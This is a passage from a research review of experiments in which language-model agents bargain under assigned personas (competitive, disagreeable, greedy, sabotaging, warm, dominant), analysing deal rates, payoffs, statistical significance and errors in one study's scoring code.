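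To separate the effects of models and personas, Jeon and colleagues used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. They trained a statistical model to predict the price from the seller's model, the seller's persona, the buyer's model and the buyer's persona. The calculation for each round starts from the average predicted price and reveals these four inputs one at a time. An input's Shapley value is the change in the prediction when that input is revealed, averaged over every possible order of revealing the inputs.

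By this measure, a competitive persona raised a seller's price by 7.33 and a cunning one by 6.24, while a competitive buyer lowered the price by 2.71. The plain averages are similar. Competitive sellers sold for 6.7 above the overall average of 49.3, and competitive buyers paid 2.9 below it. This similarity is expected because every persona meets nearly the same opponents, so the method has little imbalance to correct.

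The choice of persona affected prices about as much as the choice of model. Average selling prices ran from 40 to 55 across the six models and from 44 to 56 across the seven personas. For buyers, both ranges were about 46 to 52. In the Shapley analysis, personas moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet's prices nearly twice as much as GPT-4 Turbo's, so a persona that works well on one model may have much less effect on another.

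### Low agreeableness with one issue and with three

Jeon and colleagues describe their competitive, selfish and cunning personas as low in agreeableness. Agreeable people are warm, trusting and accommodating. Agreeableness is one of the Big Five, psychologists' standard set of personality traits, along with openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and neuroticism.

Noh and Chang (2024) ran an early test of these traits in bargaining in *LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games*. They built ten personas, one high and one low in each trait, and ran them all on GPT-4 Turbo. The low-agreeableness prompt describes a cynical, aggressive, competitive and hardheaded agent that "stretches truth", while the high-agreeableness prompt describes one that defers and yields under conflict. They did not include a default agent, so the results only compare the personas with one another.

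Each persona played against every persona, including itself, as both first and second player. In 1,000 games the two agents divided $100. In another 500 they divided 10 apples, 10 bananas and 10 crepes. Each apple, banana and crepe was worth $1, $2 and $3 respectively to the first player, and $3, $2 and $1 to the second. The agents had six rounds to agree, and both got nothing if they failed.

Only 64.3% of the games over $100 ended in a deal. This may be partly due to the instructions, which gave every agent, even those with kind personas, a tough example to imitate. In this sample turn, the speaker demands $75, refuses anything worse and explains privately that this is a lowball offer.

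In these games, the low-agreeableness and low-openness agents had the most impasses but also the highest payoffs when they made a deal. Against high-agreeableness opponents, the low-agreeableness agent averaged $67 in its deals when it moved first and $59 when it moved second. But it never reached a deal with a copy of itself, or with the high-conscientiousness or low-openness agents. When impasses are included, the personas that reached an impasse least often had the highest payoffs, and these tended to be accommodating.

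This is close to the hawk-dove pattern. Suppose two agreeable agents split $100 evenly, two disagreeable agents get nothing, and a mixed pair always reaches a deal that gives the disagreeable agent $63 on average. If a share *q* of opponents are agreeable and the rest disagreeable, a disagreeable agent earns 63*q* on average and an agreeable agent earns 50*q* + 37(1 − *q*). The disagreeable agent earns more only if *q* is above 74%. If some of the mixed talks also failed, that threshold would be higher.

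Dividing the fruit and crepes is integrative bargaining. If the first player takes all the crepes and half the bananas, each player gets $40, instead of the $30 each would get from an even split. The agents reached a deal in 89% of these games, and the low-agreeableness agent lost most of its advantage. In completed deals, the high-agreeableness agent earned about as much as the low-agreeableness agent.

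The agreeable agent got its best results from efficient trades, in which it kept most of its $3 items and gave away most of its $1 items. The disagreeable agent earned similar payoffs, but its opponent's payoff varied widely. For example, the first player can also get $40 by taking all the crepes and all the apples, which leaves the opponent only the bananas, worth $20. Demanding the apples lowers the total from $80 to $60 and gains the first player nothing.

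Noh and Chang conclude that exploitative and collaborative agents can both succeed in negotiations over several issues, depending on the opponent. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, predict the same based on research on people. They propose testing this by systematically varying the personas of both sides, using warmth and dominance instead of the Big Five.

Noh and Chang also scored the agents' messages for toxicity with Google's Perspective, a tool for detecting abusive comments. Agents with low conscientiousness or high neuroticism were the most toxic, but this evidently didn't protect them, since they were among those the low-agreeableness persona exploited most. The agent that extracted the most from its deals was not the most toxic.

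### Later tests of agreeableness

In *How Personality Traits Influence Negotiation Outcomes?*, Huang and Hadfi (2024) ran 1,499 price negotiations between copies of GPT-4, giving each buyer and seller a random mixture of all five traits. More agreeable sellers earned less (a correlation of −0.26) and conceded faster (0.26). Agreeableness hardly affected whether the two sides reached a deal, with correlations of 0.05 for sellers and 0.07 for buyers. These correlations are weak, but they resemble the results of Jeon and colleagues more than those of Noh and Chang, in that disagreeable sellers held out for more and lost few deals as a result.

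The trait also changes an agent's offers. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) tracked how far buyers in a simulated dispute lowered their demand for a full refund. Highly agreeable buyers had given up more than 40% of it by the final turns, while disagreeable buyers gave up less than 10% for most of the conversation and resolved the dispute less often.

*Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent test of whether the opponent's persona matters. A buyer and a seller argue over a jersey bought for a sick nephew, and must settle a refund, negative reviews and apologies. Both agents had Big Five profiles, and each pair used one of three models: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Gemini 2.0 Flash. An agent's own agreeableness lowered its score in all three models, while having an agreeable partner raised the score significantly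 only for Claude. Kwon and colleagues entered the two agents' traits as separate terms, so they didn't directly test whether toughness helps more against an agreeable partner than against a disagreeable one.

These effects may not carry over to people. In the 248 human conversations that Kwon and colleagues used for comparison, no personality trait predicted a person's score. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (Cohen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between 2,000 simulated conversations and a parallel study with 290 people. Both used hiring negotiations and situations in which an AI agent had reason to hide information. The simulated users' agreeableness and extraversion strongly affected the results, while for real users the AI agent's design mattered more, especially whether it revealed its reasoning. However, only 25 of the 290 people scored low on agreeableness,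 so the study had little chance of detecting what disagreeable people do differently.

### Personas that end the talks

Impasses were much more common when Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026), in *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, gave the buyer and the seller the *same* persona. Their disagreeable prompt is a list of adjectives: very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish, very distrustful, very cold, very harsh and very unsympathetic. They also tested an agreeable prompt and a more neutral description of a disagreeable person, "direct, candid, independent-minded, skeptical of consensus", who prefers efficiency to diplomacy. Each figure below is the deal rate over 100 negotiations about consumer products:

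| Model | Agreeable | Default | Neutral wording | Disagreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 37% | 16% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60% | 31% | 10% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 26% | 18% | 7% | 0% |

Two disagreeable agents gained almost nothing from bargaining with each other. Even the neutral wording more than halved the deal rate in every model, so the hostile adjectives were not the only cause, but with them the agents reached almost no deals.

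Keluskar and colleagues checked whether the disagreeable agents had stopped bargaining. GPT-4o agents still moved away from their opening offer in 90% of negotiations, compared with 95% for default agents. They made counter-offers as usual but then declined to accept anything. DeepSeek's agents also became more rigid, moving in only 47% of negotiations, compared with 88% by default. In GPT-4o, then, the persona mainly affected whether agents accepted offers, which can't be judged from the tone of their messages or the size of their opening offers.

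Negotiations can also collapse when only one side is disagreeable. *SOTOPIA-S4* (2025) simulated job candidates negotiating salary and other terms with an AI hiring manager. Highly agreeable candidates reached a deal 95% of the time, and disagreeable ones never did. The disagreeable candidates still averaged 4,180 points, compared with 5,228 for the agreeable ones, so the points can't be earnings from completed deals and are a poor measure of the persona's value.

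*Deal Me Maybe* used emotions as personas. Five models bargained against copies of themselves over 350 products, with every combination of six emotional states for the buyer and the seller, including a neutral state with no emotional prompt. In half the negotiations, the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost, so no acceptable deal existed and the overall deal rate should not have exceeded 50%. Neutral buyers reached a deal in 15.3% of all their negotiations, happy buyers in 28.9% and angry buyers in 0.39%.

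Sellers cut their prices about three times as steeply for angry buyers as for happy ones, but the angry buyers almost never accepted the lower prices, and 87% of their talks ended in rejection. Fearful buyers had a milder version of the same problem, closing only 3.5% of their talks. When they did make a deal, they got 17.4% off the retail price, compared with 10.1% for happy buyers. Averaged over all negotiations, with failed talks counted as no discount, happy buyers saved about 2.9% of the retail price and fearful buyers 0.6%.

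The published anger prompt tells the buyer to resist aggressive requests for discounts and to reinforce value, which is advice for a seller. This mismatch probably doesn't fully explain the results, because they were similar when the prompt contained only the name of the emotion.

The tough agents of Jeon and colleagues closed more than nine deals in ten, while the very uncooperative agents of Keluskar and colleagues closed almost none. The wording of the prompts probably accounts for some of the difference. The competitive buyer in the printed sample game is told to outdo its opponent and spend as little as possible, and it can't get the object cheaply without making a deal. An agent told only that it is very uncooperative has no such reason to accept an offer. The default agents also differed, reaching a deal in at least 90% of rounds for Jeon and colleagues but in only 18% to 37% for Keluskar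 and colleagues. A persona that made agents slightly less willing to accept would therefore lower the deal rate far more in the second setting.

Models may also fail to be as tough as their prompts require. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) tested an automated freight broker against trucking companies with several bargaining personas. The "hardliner" and "anchoring" companies had to open near the top of the price range, concede slowly and walk away after eight or nine rounds. Language models playing these roles reached deals 63.0% of the time, compared with 4.4% for simple scripts given the same rules, apparently because the models sometimes ignored the instruction to walk away. The broker also saved more money against the models than against the scripts. Some personas may therefore have low impasse rates only because the model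 concedes when it is instructed to walk away.

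## Greedy and sabotaging parties in a six-party negotiation

A tough agent can always block a two-party sale, but in a six-party negotiation the others may be able to make a deal without it. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, tested this by giving greedy or sabotaging instructions to some of the agents in a six-party negotiation. With GPT-4 in every role, greed did by far the most damage in the party that led the talks. Greed in the other parties had a smaller effect, and later replications on other models sometimes found the opposite effect.

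### Six parties and 720 possible deals

The game adapts a classroom negotiation exercise. A company wants to build a sports complex on the coast, and the parties have to settle five issues: the size of a government grant, whether to build on land or at sea, how strictly to protect the environment, how much to compensate neighboring cities, and how many jobs to reserve for union members. Each issue has three to five options, which gives 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 × 5 = 720 possible deals.

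Each party has a secret score sheet that gives points for every option, up to 100 for its ideal deal. It also has a minimum score, which works like a reservation price. If the talks fail, each party gets its minimum. The figures below come from a reworded version of the game that uses the same scores:

| Party | What it cares about most | Minimum score |
|---|---|---|
| Company (leads, has a veto) | A large grant | 55 |
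| Ministry (pays the grant, has a veto) | A small grant | 65 |
| Environmental group | Strict protection, building on land | 50 |
| Workers' union | Jobs for its members | 50 |
| Governor | A large grant | 30 |
| Neighboring cities | High compensation | 31 |

A deal is acceptable if at least five parties reach their minimum, including the company and the ministry. Only 55 of the 720 deals are acceptable, and 12 satisfy all six parties. The score sheets show that 20 of the 55 leave the environmental group below its minimum, so the other parties often don't need its agreement.

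The company opens by proposing its ideal deal. The six agents then take 24 turns in random order, four each. In each turn, an agent supports an earlier deal or proposes a new one. Agents see the last six messages and reason in a private scratchpad. After the last turn, the company proposes a final deal, which alone decides the outcome.

*Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (García, Hájková and colleagues, 2025) points out that the other agents don't vote on that final deal. The software checks the deal against each party's score sheet and records a yes from every party that reaches its minimum. This prevents a problem seen in the single-item sales, where some opponents accepted deals at a loss and so inflated the gains of tough agents. But the other five parties can then affect the result only by persuading the company.

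### Greed as a weight on an agent's own score

Abdelnabi and colleagues describe each attitude as a different way of valuing deals. Agent *i* gives a deal π the value

*f*(π) = *wᵢSᵢ*(π) + Σ *wⱼSⱼ*\*(π),

where *Sᵢ* is its own score, *Sⱼ*\* is its estimate of party *j*'s score, and the sum runs over the other five parties. It has to estimate their scores because the score sheets are secret. Among the deals that exceed its own minimum, it proposes the one with the highest value.

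The weights *w* represent an agent's attitude. A compromising agent gives its own score no more weight than anyone else's. A greedy agent gives its own score far more weight. A saboteur does too, and if it has a target, it gives that party's score a negative weight.

Suppose deal A gives the agent 80 points and each other party 40, while deal B gives the agent 60 and each other party 65.

| Weights | Value of deal A | Value of deal B | Choice |
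|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 on every party | 46.7 | 64.2 | B |
| 0.75 on self, 0.05 on each other party | 70 | 61.25 | A |

If the other five parties share the remaining weight equally, the agent switches from B to A when its weight on itself passes 5/9, or about 0.56. Deal A would probably fail in the actual game, because 40 points is below the minimum of the union, the environmental group and at least one of the two parties with a veto. So an agent that ignores the other scores takes a larger share and also tends to propose deals that can't pass.

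The agents receive only a verbal description of the attitude, not this formula or any weights. The compromising prompt calls for balance, flexibility and empathy. The greedy prompt states that the agent would like to "maximize your score as much as possible" and may use any negotiation tactic. It also includes a suggestion to concede on issues that matter little to the agent and a warning not to ruin the deal completely. The greedy prompt mainly sets a goal, and nothing in it calls for rudeness.

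The experiment therefore compares a greedy persona with a cooperative one and has no default agent. The personas also come with different reasoning instructions, with compromising agents told to consider the others' preferences and add up their own scores, and greedy agents told to watch the others and plan how to gain more. Reasoning instructions matter a lot in this game. When all six GPT-4 agents were compromising, their success rate ranged from 15% to 81% depending on which reasoning steps the prompt included. Abdelnabi and colleagues used the 81% version as their baseline.

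### GPT-4 with greedy parties

They ran each variant about 20 times:

| Greedy or sabotaging parties | Acceptable final deal | Deal satisfying all six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 33% |
| Environmental group greedy | 57% | 30% |
| Union and governor greedy | 65% | 15% |
| Company greedy | 27% | 9% |
| Saboteur that picks its own target | 63% | – |
| Saboteur with an assigned target | 58% | – |

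When prompted to be greedy, the agent playing the environmental group proposed deals that were worth more to itself than those it proposed when prompted to compromise, but they still had a fairly high average score across all six parties. When prompted to sabotage the negotiation, it also proposed deals that were good for itself, but they were much worse for the six parties as a whole.

The greedy agent could keep a friendly tone. In one printed turn, the environmental group thanks everyone for their efforts and asks for stricter protection. In return, it offers to support the others on the grant, the compensation and the jobs. It loses no points by doing so, because none of those three issues affects its score. It proposes the largest grant, the highest compensation and full union preference, along with everything it wants for itself. By the score sheets, that deal would give the group all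 100 of its points, but the company would get 35 and the ministry 44, and both have a veto.

GPT-3.5 failed to propose deals that matched its incentives. In the example that Abdelnabi and colleagues plot, a GPT-3.5 saboteur's proposals neither maximized its own score nor lowered the others'. This may have more to do with poor arithmetic than with unwillingness to follow the incentive, since an agent can't be greedy very effectively if it can't tell which deals are good for it. Even in the compromising game, 19% of the deals that GPT-3.5 agents proposed were below their own minimum, compared with 1.4% for GPT-4. GPT-3.5 was also worse at guessing which options the other parties preferred, getting 42% right before any discussion, compared with 61% for GPT-4.

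### Who gained

The greedy agent did very well in some games. In one session that Abdelnabi and colleagues show, the parties agreed on a deal that gave it the highest possible score. They conclude that the final deal can over-reward a greedy agent at the expense of the other parties, including the company. But they don't report an overall payoff that includes the failed talks.

The deal rates can be used to estimate how much more a greedy agent needed from each deal to come out ahead. The environmental group gets 50 points when the talks fail. Its greed lowered the success rate from 81% to 57%, so its average gain over 50 points per deal had to be 1.42 times as large (81/57) to make up for the extra failures. If it usually got 70 points when compromising, it needed an average of about 78 when greedy. The acceptable deals that meet its minimum give it 55, 70, 77 or 100 points, so it would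 have to get 100 at least occasionally. Only 2 of the 55 acceptable deals give it that many.

Two printed examples show how a greedy environmental group can make a lot of progress toward its demands and still end up without a deal. In both, the company concludes that everyone supports the group's two demands, building on land and the strictest environmental protection. In the first, it notices that its own score would fall to 44, so it raises the grant and cuts the compensation to get back to exactly 55. By the score sheets, this leaves the ministry with 54 points, 11 below its minimum, so the ministry's veto blocks the deal. In the second, the company proposes a deal that suits the other five parties but gives itself only 49 points.

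In each case the company conceded too much to the greedy party and then couldn't satisfy both itself and the ministry. The compromising prompt given to the greedy party's opponents encouraged this, because it described them as very open to any compromise above their minimum.

The union and the governor both want a large grant, which the ministry would have to pay, and only 4 of the 55 acceptable deals include the largest grant. When these two parties were greedy, more talks failed, and the company's proposals gave the ministry slightly lower and more variable scores. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that these scores explain the additional failures.

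### Why the leader's greed did the most damage

The company writes the final deal, so if it is greedy, its demands go straight into the proposal. Most acceptable deals are only modestly good for it. On average they give it about 61 points, 6 above its minimum, and none gives it more than 77. The number of acceptable deals therefore falls quickly as it asks for more:

| Lowest score the company will propose for itself | Acceptable deals left |
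|---|---|
| 55 | 55 |
| 60 | 30 |
| 65 | 12 |
| 70 | 6 |
| 78 | 0 |

A greedy environmental group has a much smaller effect. Even if it refused every deal worth less than 60 points to it, 10 above its real minimum, 47 of the 55 deals would still pass, because the other five parties could usually agree without it.

Abdelnabi and colleagues also tested GPT-4 with fewer acceptable deals. They kept all six agents compromising but raised the parties' minimums, which ruled out more than two-thirds of the acceptable deals and left 17. The agents then succeeded 30% of the time, close to the 27% with a greedy company.

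Greed almost certainly lowered the company's own score. Its deal rate fell to a third of what it was when compromising, so it needed three times the gain per deal to break even. If it got an average acceptable deal when compromising, it needed about 74 points per deal when greedy, and only two of the 55 deals give it that much. The company also gets a 10-point bonus when all six parties agree, which happened in 33% of the compromising games but only 9% of the games with a greedy company.

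The leader's role also mattered when no agent was greedy. Using GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4 for the company, which led the negotiation, lowered the success rate from 81% to 50%. Using GPT-3.5 for both the union and the governor lowered it only to 62%, even though this weakened two agents instead of one.

### The saboteurs

The environmental group was again the saboteur, with instructions to prevent any deal. According to its prompt, it gets 150 points if the talks fail, more than any deal could give it. The prompt also explains that under the voting rule the saboteur already counts as one refusal, so it needs only one more party to refuse. It should therefore push for deals that one party will dislike and the others may support.

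Some of the moderate drop in success rates, to 63% and 58%, probably comes from a stricter test. In games with a saboteur, a deal had to satisfy all five of the other parties. Only 32 of the 55 acceptable deals do that, so the game was harder even if the other parties ignored the saboteur. When all the agents were compromising and 30 deals were acceptable, GPT-4 succeeded 65% of the time. Games with a saboteur that chose its own target succeeded almost as often, so its arguments may have had little effect.

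The transcripts are consistent with that explanation. The saboteur's proposals differed so much from the majority's that at least one agent noted the difference in its scratchpad. The other agents often repeated the majority's position. Sabotage was more effective when the saboteur was assigned a target, especially when its demands matched those of the company and the ministry. The target then got a lower score in the final deal. A saboteur may therefore be better at turning a coalition against one party than at stopping a deal.

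### Two other models

Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, repeated these variants with GPT-4o mini and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, running each one 20 times. Their results also cover games in which all six parties were greedy:

| Greedy or sabotaging parties | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 85% |
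| Environmental group greedy | 80% | 95% |
| Union and governor greedy | 95% | 75% |
| Company greedy | 45% | 50% |
| All six greedy | 50% | 15% |
| Saboteur that picks its own target | 90% | 85% |
| Saboteur with an assigned target | 70% | 85% |

Both models reached more deals when the environmental group was greedy. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues suggest that its firmness may have led the others to concede earlier or form broader coalitions. Another possible reason is that the group pushed the company toward something the ministry also wanted. On the score sheets, the ministry also gets more points for environmental protection, and only 3 of the 55 acceptable deals include the weakest level of it. The group's other demand, building on land, would have made a deal harder to reach, since only 10 of the 55 include it.

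But the increase may also be chance. For GPT-4o mini, it was a rise from 11 successes to 16. Suppose greed makes no difference. Then the 27 successes in the 40 games fell into the two groups of 20 at random, and the probability that the greedy group got exactly 16 of them is

C(27, 16) × C(13, 4) / C(40, 20) ≈ 6.8%,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Adding the probabilities of all the more uneven splits, and of equally uneven splits in the other direction, gives 18%. A difference this large would therefore turn up by luck almost one time in five. Qwen's rise, from 17 successes to 19, is weaker still. Even with the two models combined, 28 successes in 40 games became 35 in 40, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

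When all six parties were greedy, Qwen's successes fell from 17 to 3. By the same calculation, a drop this large would happen by chance only about once in 50,000 tries. GPT-4o mini's success rate fell from 55% to 50%, a difference of one game. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues describe performance as declining when everyone is greedy, but only Qwen's results support this.

The original GPT-4 results also require caution because each variant had only about 20 games. The fall from 81% to 57% with a greedy environmental group is roughly a fall from 16 successes to 11, which is as weak as the evidence from GPT-4o mini's equal and opposite rise. The fall to 27% with a greedy company is about 16 successes to 5, which would happen by chance only about once in 800 tries. For Qwen, the greedy company's fall from 17 to 10 would happen by chance about 4% of the time, and for GPT-4o mini the fall from 11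 to 9 is too small to be evidence by itself. Overall, there is good evidence that a greedy leader prevents deals, at least in GPT-4, but no good evidence that a single greedy party without a veto makes deals more or less likely.

It is also unclear whether adding more greedy parties does more damage. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues cite the original study's GPT-4 success rates, which were 26% when all six parties were greedy and 27% when only the company was. GPT-4o mini's rates for these two variants were also close, so the greed of the other five parties apparently had no further effect in either model. Qwen's success rate did fall further, from 50% with only a greedy company to 15% with six greedy parties, as it would if tough agents do well mainly against soft ones. This difference between Qwen and GPT-4o mini matches how strongly each followed the greedy prompt. A greedy environmental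 group finished about 25 points above the group's average score with Qwen, but only 13 above it with GPT-4o mini.

GPT-4o mini's 55% baseline, from the variant with no greedy parties, may be unusually low. The model reached more deals in all four variants where a party other than the company was greedy or sabotaging. García and colleagues got 70% and 80% from the same model in the compromising game with two versions of the prompt, though they ran each version only 10 times and scored the deals somewhat differently.

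The greedy games went far worse. GPT-4o mini never reached an acceptable final deal in 10 games, and the smaller Qwen 2.5 32B succeeded in 30%. The paper doesn't say which parties were greedy, but the company was probably one of them. In another version of the greedy game, the company was the only agent, so the greedy prompt could only have applied to it. That version failed every time. The saboteur games succeeded 70% to 100% of the time.

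### How much the other parties' words matter

García and colleagues used those solo runs to test whether the parties needed to talk. In the compromising game, the company read the public rules and proposed a final deal without hearing from anyone. With GPT-4o mini, a single call to the model produced an acceptable deal in 90% of games, compared with 80% after a full negotiation. The company can learn most of what it needs from the public description, such as that the environmental group wants strict protection and the neighboring cities want compensation.

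They conclude that the game mostly measures how well the leading agent infers a compromise from the rules. This would explain why saboteurs did so little damage to these models and why the company's own attitude mattered more. But the conclusion is probably too strong as a general claim. With a different set of reasoning steps, GPT-4o mini succeeded 70% of the time after a negotiation and only 30% of the time alone, so the other parties' messages sometimes help.

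García and colleagues also argue that the game is nearly zero-sum among acceptable deals, because moving from one acceptable deal to another almost always hurts somebody. But the total still varies. By their figures, the average score per party ranges from 51.5 to 69.8 across these deals. A greedy agent can therefore lower the total even when a deal passes, as Alice does in the pizza example.

### Faults in the scoring

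Carrasco Pollo and colleagues found several errors in the original code. The most important concerns the company's minimum score. The rules promise the company 10 extra points only if all six parties agree, but the evaluation script lowered its minimum by 10 in every case. A count of all 720 deals against the published score sheets shows the effect:

| How the company's minimum works | Acceptable deals |
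|---|---|
| Always 55 | 55 |
| 55, with a 10-point bonus if all six agree | 77 |
| Always 45 | 108 |

The faulty script therefore nearly doubled the number of deals that counted as successes. The middle row probably explains why García and colleagues report 77 acceptable deals for a game that Abdelnabi and colleagues describe as having 55. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues kept the minimum at 55, so their success rates come from a stricter test than the script's.

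If Abdelnabi and colleagues used this script for their published figures, it would have inflated some variants' success rates more than others, especially where the company gives too much away. In the example where the company proposed a deal worth only 49 points to itself, the script would have counted the deal as a success. Under the lower minimum, the number of acceptable deals that give the environmental group all 100 points rises from 2 to 10, a much bigger increase than for deals in general. The true success rate with a greedy environmental group may therefore be below 57%. A greedy company would rarely propose a deal worth 45 to 54 points to itself, so its 27% is probably less inflated than the 81% baseline. The gap between a compromising company and a greedy one could therefore be smaller than the published figures suggest.

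In another error, the software used the company's last readable proposal when it couldn't read the final one, which could turn a failed game into a success. The paper also requires each party's score to exceed its minimum, but the code accepted a score equal to the minimum. Four of the 55 acceptable deals give the company exactly its minimum score of 55, so this difference changes the count.

A formatting problem mainly affected weaker models. If an agent left out the markers around its public answer, the software showed its private reasoning to everyone. The other agents could then read what it wanted, which might have made a deal easier to find. GPT-4 followed the format, so this probably didn't affect the greedy and sabotage results. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues say that the errors don't invalidate the original study, and the damage from a greedy leader is probably too large for the errors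 to explain. But the errors make it unsafe to compare GPT-4's percentages directly with those of the two newer models.

### When the agents really vote

In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) built a related game in which agents cast real votes. Five parties take turns proposing a deal, and the others vote on each proposal immediately. The first proposal with four supporters, including its proposer, becomes the agreement, so no single party controls the final proposal. One party is a secret saboteur. Another role is a hard bargainer that demands more than its minimum and concedes only when it has evidence that the others won't offer more.

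When agents had no record of how the others behaved in earlier games, the agreement rate ranged from 41.5% with xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast in reasoning mode to 99.5% with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini in non-reasoning mode. But about two-thirds of GPT-5.4 Mini's agreements were invalid because a party had accepted a deal below its minimum. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 Mini still reached agreement in 95.5% of games, and the share of invalid agreements fell to about 15%. Grok's reasoning mode produced no invalid agreements. The automatic vote in the older game hides this difference because it never lets a party other than the leader accept a deal below its minimum.

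Sarker and colleagues also let agents rate one another after each game and carry the ratings into the next. The agents identified the saboteur within a few games, but this didn't reliably lead to more agreements. When the prompt explained how to use the ratings in proposals and votes, the agreement rate rose by up to 23 percentage points.

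## Warm and dominant agents in a tournament of 180,000 negotiations

In the experiments so far, researchers compared a few personas they had written themselves. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) instead invited the public to write the prompts and entered the resulting agents in a tournament. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) analyzed 180,098 negotiations between agents that 278 people had designed. Warm agents got slightly worse terms than cold ones, but they closed many more deals and earned more overall. Dominant agents got better terms in two of the four games, but they clearly earned more overall in only one.

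### The tournament

In the first round, 254 people each submitted a prompt, and their agents bargained over the price of a used table. In the final round, 197 people submitted prompts for three games: the sale of a used chair, a rental contract and a job contract. Every agent met every other agent twice in each game, once in each role. The final round therefore had 197 × 196 = 38,612 negotiations per game.

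In the chair game, the seller could sell the chair back to a store for $40, and the buyer could get a similar one there for $120. These alternatives worked like reservation prices, so the surplus was $80. An agent's payoff was how much better its price was than its alternative, and an impasse counted as zero. The two contract games were integrative. An impasse gave each side 500 points, while a deal gave each side an average of about 2,150 points in the job game and 2,750 in the rental game.

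Agents therefore lost a lot when they reached an impasse, which happened often. The average deal rate was 75% for the used table, 68% for the chair, 69% for the job contract and 63% for the rental contract.

Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, set to give fairly predictable replies. Its instructions were to pretend that it had never learned anything about negotiation and to base all its behavior on the participant's advice. There was no default agent, so the results compare the participants' prompts only with one another.

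### Scoring prompts for warmth and dominance

Many psychologists describe how people interact using two dimensions, warmth and dominance. A warm negotiator is friendly and tries to understand the other side, and a dominant one is assertive and pushes for its own interests. The two dimensions are separate, so a negotiator can be both warm and dominant, or neither.

Vaccaro and colleagues had another OpenAI model, GPT-4.5, rate from 0 to 100 how much each prompt emphasized warmth and dominance. The examples of dominance in its instructions included setting an anchor, using an outside alternative as leverage and answering offers in ways that benefit the agent. A courteous prompt that tells the agent to open high can therefore score well on both scales. Neither scale measures deceit. An insulting, greedy persona like NegotiationArena's cunning one would presumably score high on dominance and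 very low on warmth.

They then fitted a regression for each outcome:

outcome = β₀ + β₁ × warmth + β₂ × dominance + error.

Here β₁ is the expected difference in the outcome between two prompts one point apart in warmth and equal in dominance, and β₂ is the same for dominance. For whether a deal happened, they used a logistic regression, whose left-hand side is the log odds of a deal, ln(*d*/(1 − *d*)).

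Each prompt in the final round took part in 392 negotiations per game. These negotiations are not independent evidence about warmth, because the same prompt produced them all, so the study in effect compares a few hundred prompts rather than 180,000 negotiations. Vaccaro and colleagues allowed for this by clustering the standard errors, which widens the margins of error.

### Worse terms but more deals

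The figures below show how much more or less an agent earned when its prompt scored 50 points higher on one trait and the same on the other. Figures in parentheses are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Game | Warmth: payoff when a deal is made | Warmth: overall payoff | Dominance: payoff when a deal is made | Dominance: overall payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used table | −$6 | +$6 | (+$0.50) | (−$1) |
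| Chair | (−$1) | +$3 | +$4 | +$3 |
| Job contract | −33 points | +112 points | +28 points | (+26 points) |
| Rental contract | −90 points | +226 points | (+10 points) | (−17 points) |

Warmth raised the overall payoff in all four games, though it lowered the payoff from a completed deal in three of them. The formula for the overall payoff explains how both can be true. With deal rate *d*, payoff when a deal is made *g* and fallback *f*, a small change in an agent's style changes its overall payoff by about

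(*g* − *f*) × Δ*d* + *d* × Δ*g*.

In the rental game, a deal was worth about 2,250 points more than an impasse. The warmer agent lost 90 points per deal, or about 56 points per negotiation, since 63% of talks ended in a deal. It still earned 226 points more overall, so its additional deals must have added about 282 points per negotiation. That requires a deal rate about 13 percentage points higher.

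The same calculation gives an increase of about 21 points for the used table, 9 for the chair and 8 for the job contract. The logistic regressions also show a clear positive effect of warmth on the deal rate in every game.

These differences are substantial. In the rental game, the standard deviation of the agents' average scores was 208 points, so 50 points of warmth was worth slightly more than the typical gap between an agent and the average. In the chair game, it was worth about two-thirds of the typical gap. Warmth and dominance together explain about 1% or less of the variation in payoffs between single negotiations, mostly because a single result depends so heavily on whether the talks fail.

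Warm agents' lower payoff per deal may be partly due to their additional deals, which were probably with tougher opponents. Every agent faced the same opponents, so researchers could check this by comparing a warm and a cold agent's prices only against opponents with whom both reached a deal.

The participants seem to have expected the opposite result. Of the people who entered both rounds, 157 could be matched with their earlier prompts. After seeing how their first agents had performed, they wrote second prompts that were, on average, less warm and more dominant.

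### Where dominance paid

Dominance clearly raised the overall payoff only in the chair game. In the used table sale, which was also distributive, dominance had no visible effect on either payoff. The reason is unclear, because the two games used different prompts and objects. These results are not enough to conclude that dominance raises payoffs in distributive bargaining generally.

In the regressions, dominance had no statistically significant effect on the deal rate in any of the four games. The estimates were slightly positive for the two sales and slightly negative for the two contracts. Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, an article published by MIT's business school, reports that aggressive agents were more likely to reach an impasse. But an agent that people would call aggressive is usually cold as well as dominant, and colder agents reached more impasses.

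When dominant agents made a deal, they created only slightly less joint value. A 50-point increase in dominance lowered the two sides' combined score by about 7 points out of 4,300 in the job game and 17 out of 5,500 in the rental game. Impasses accounted for nearly all the joint value that agents failed to create.

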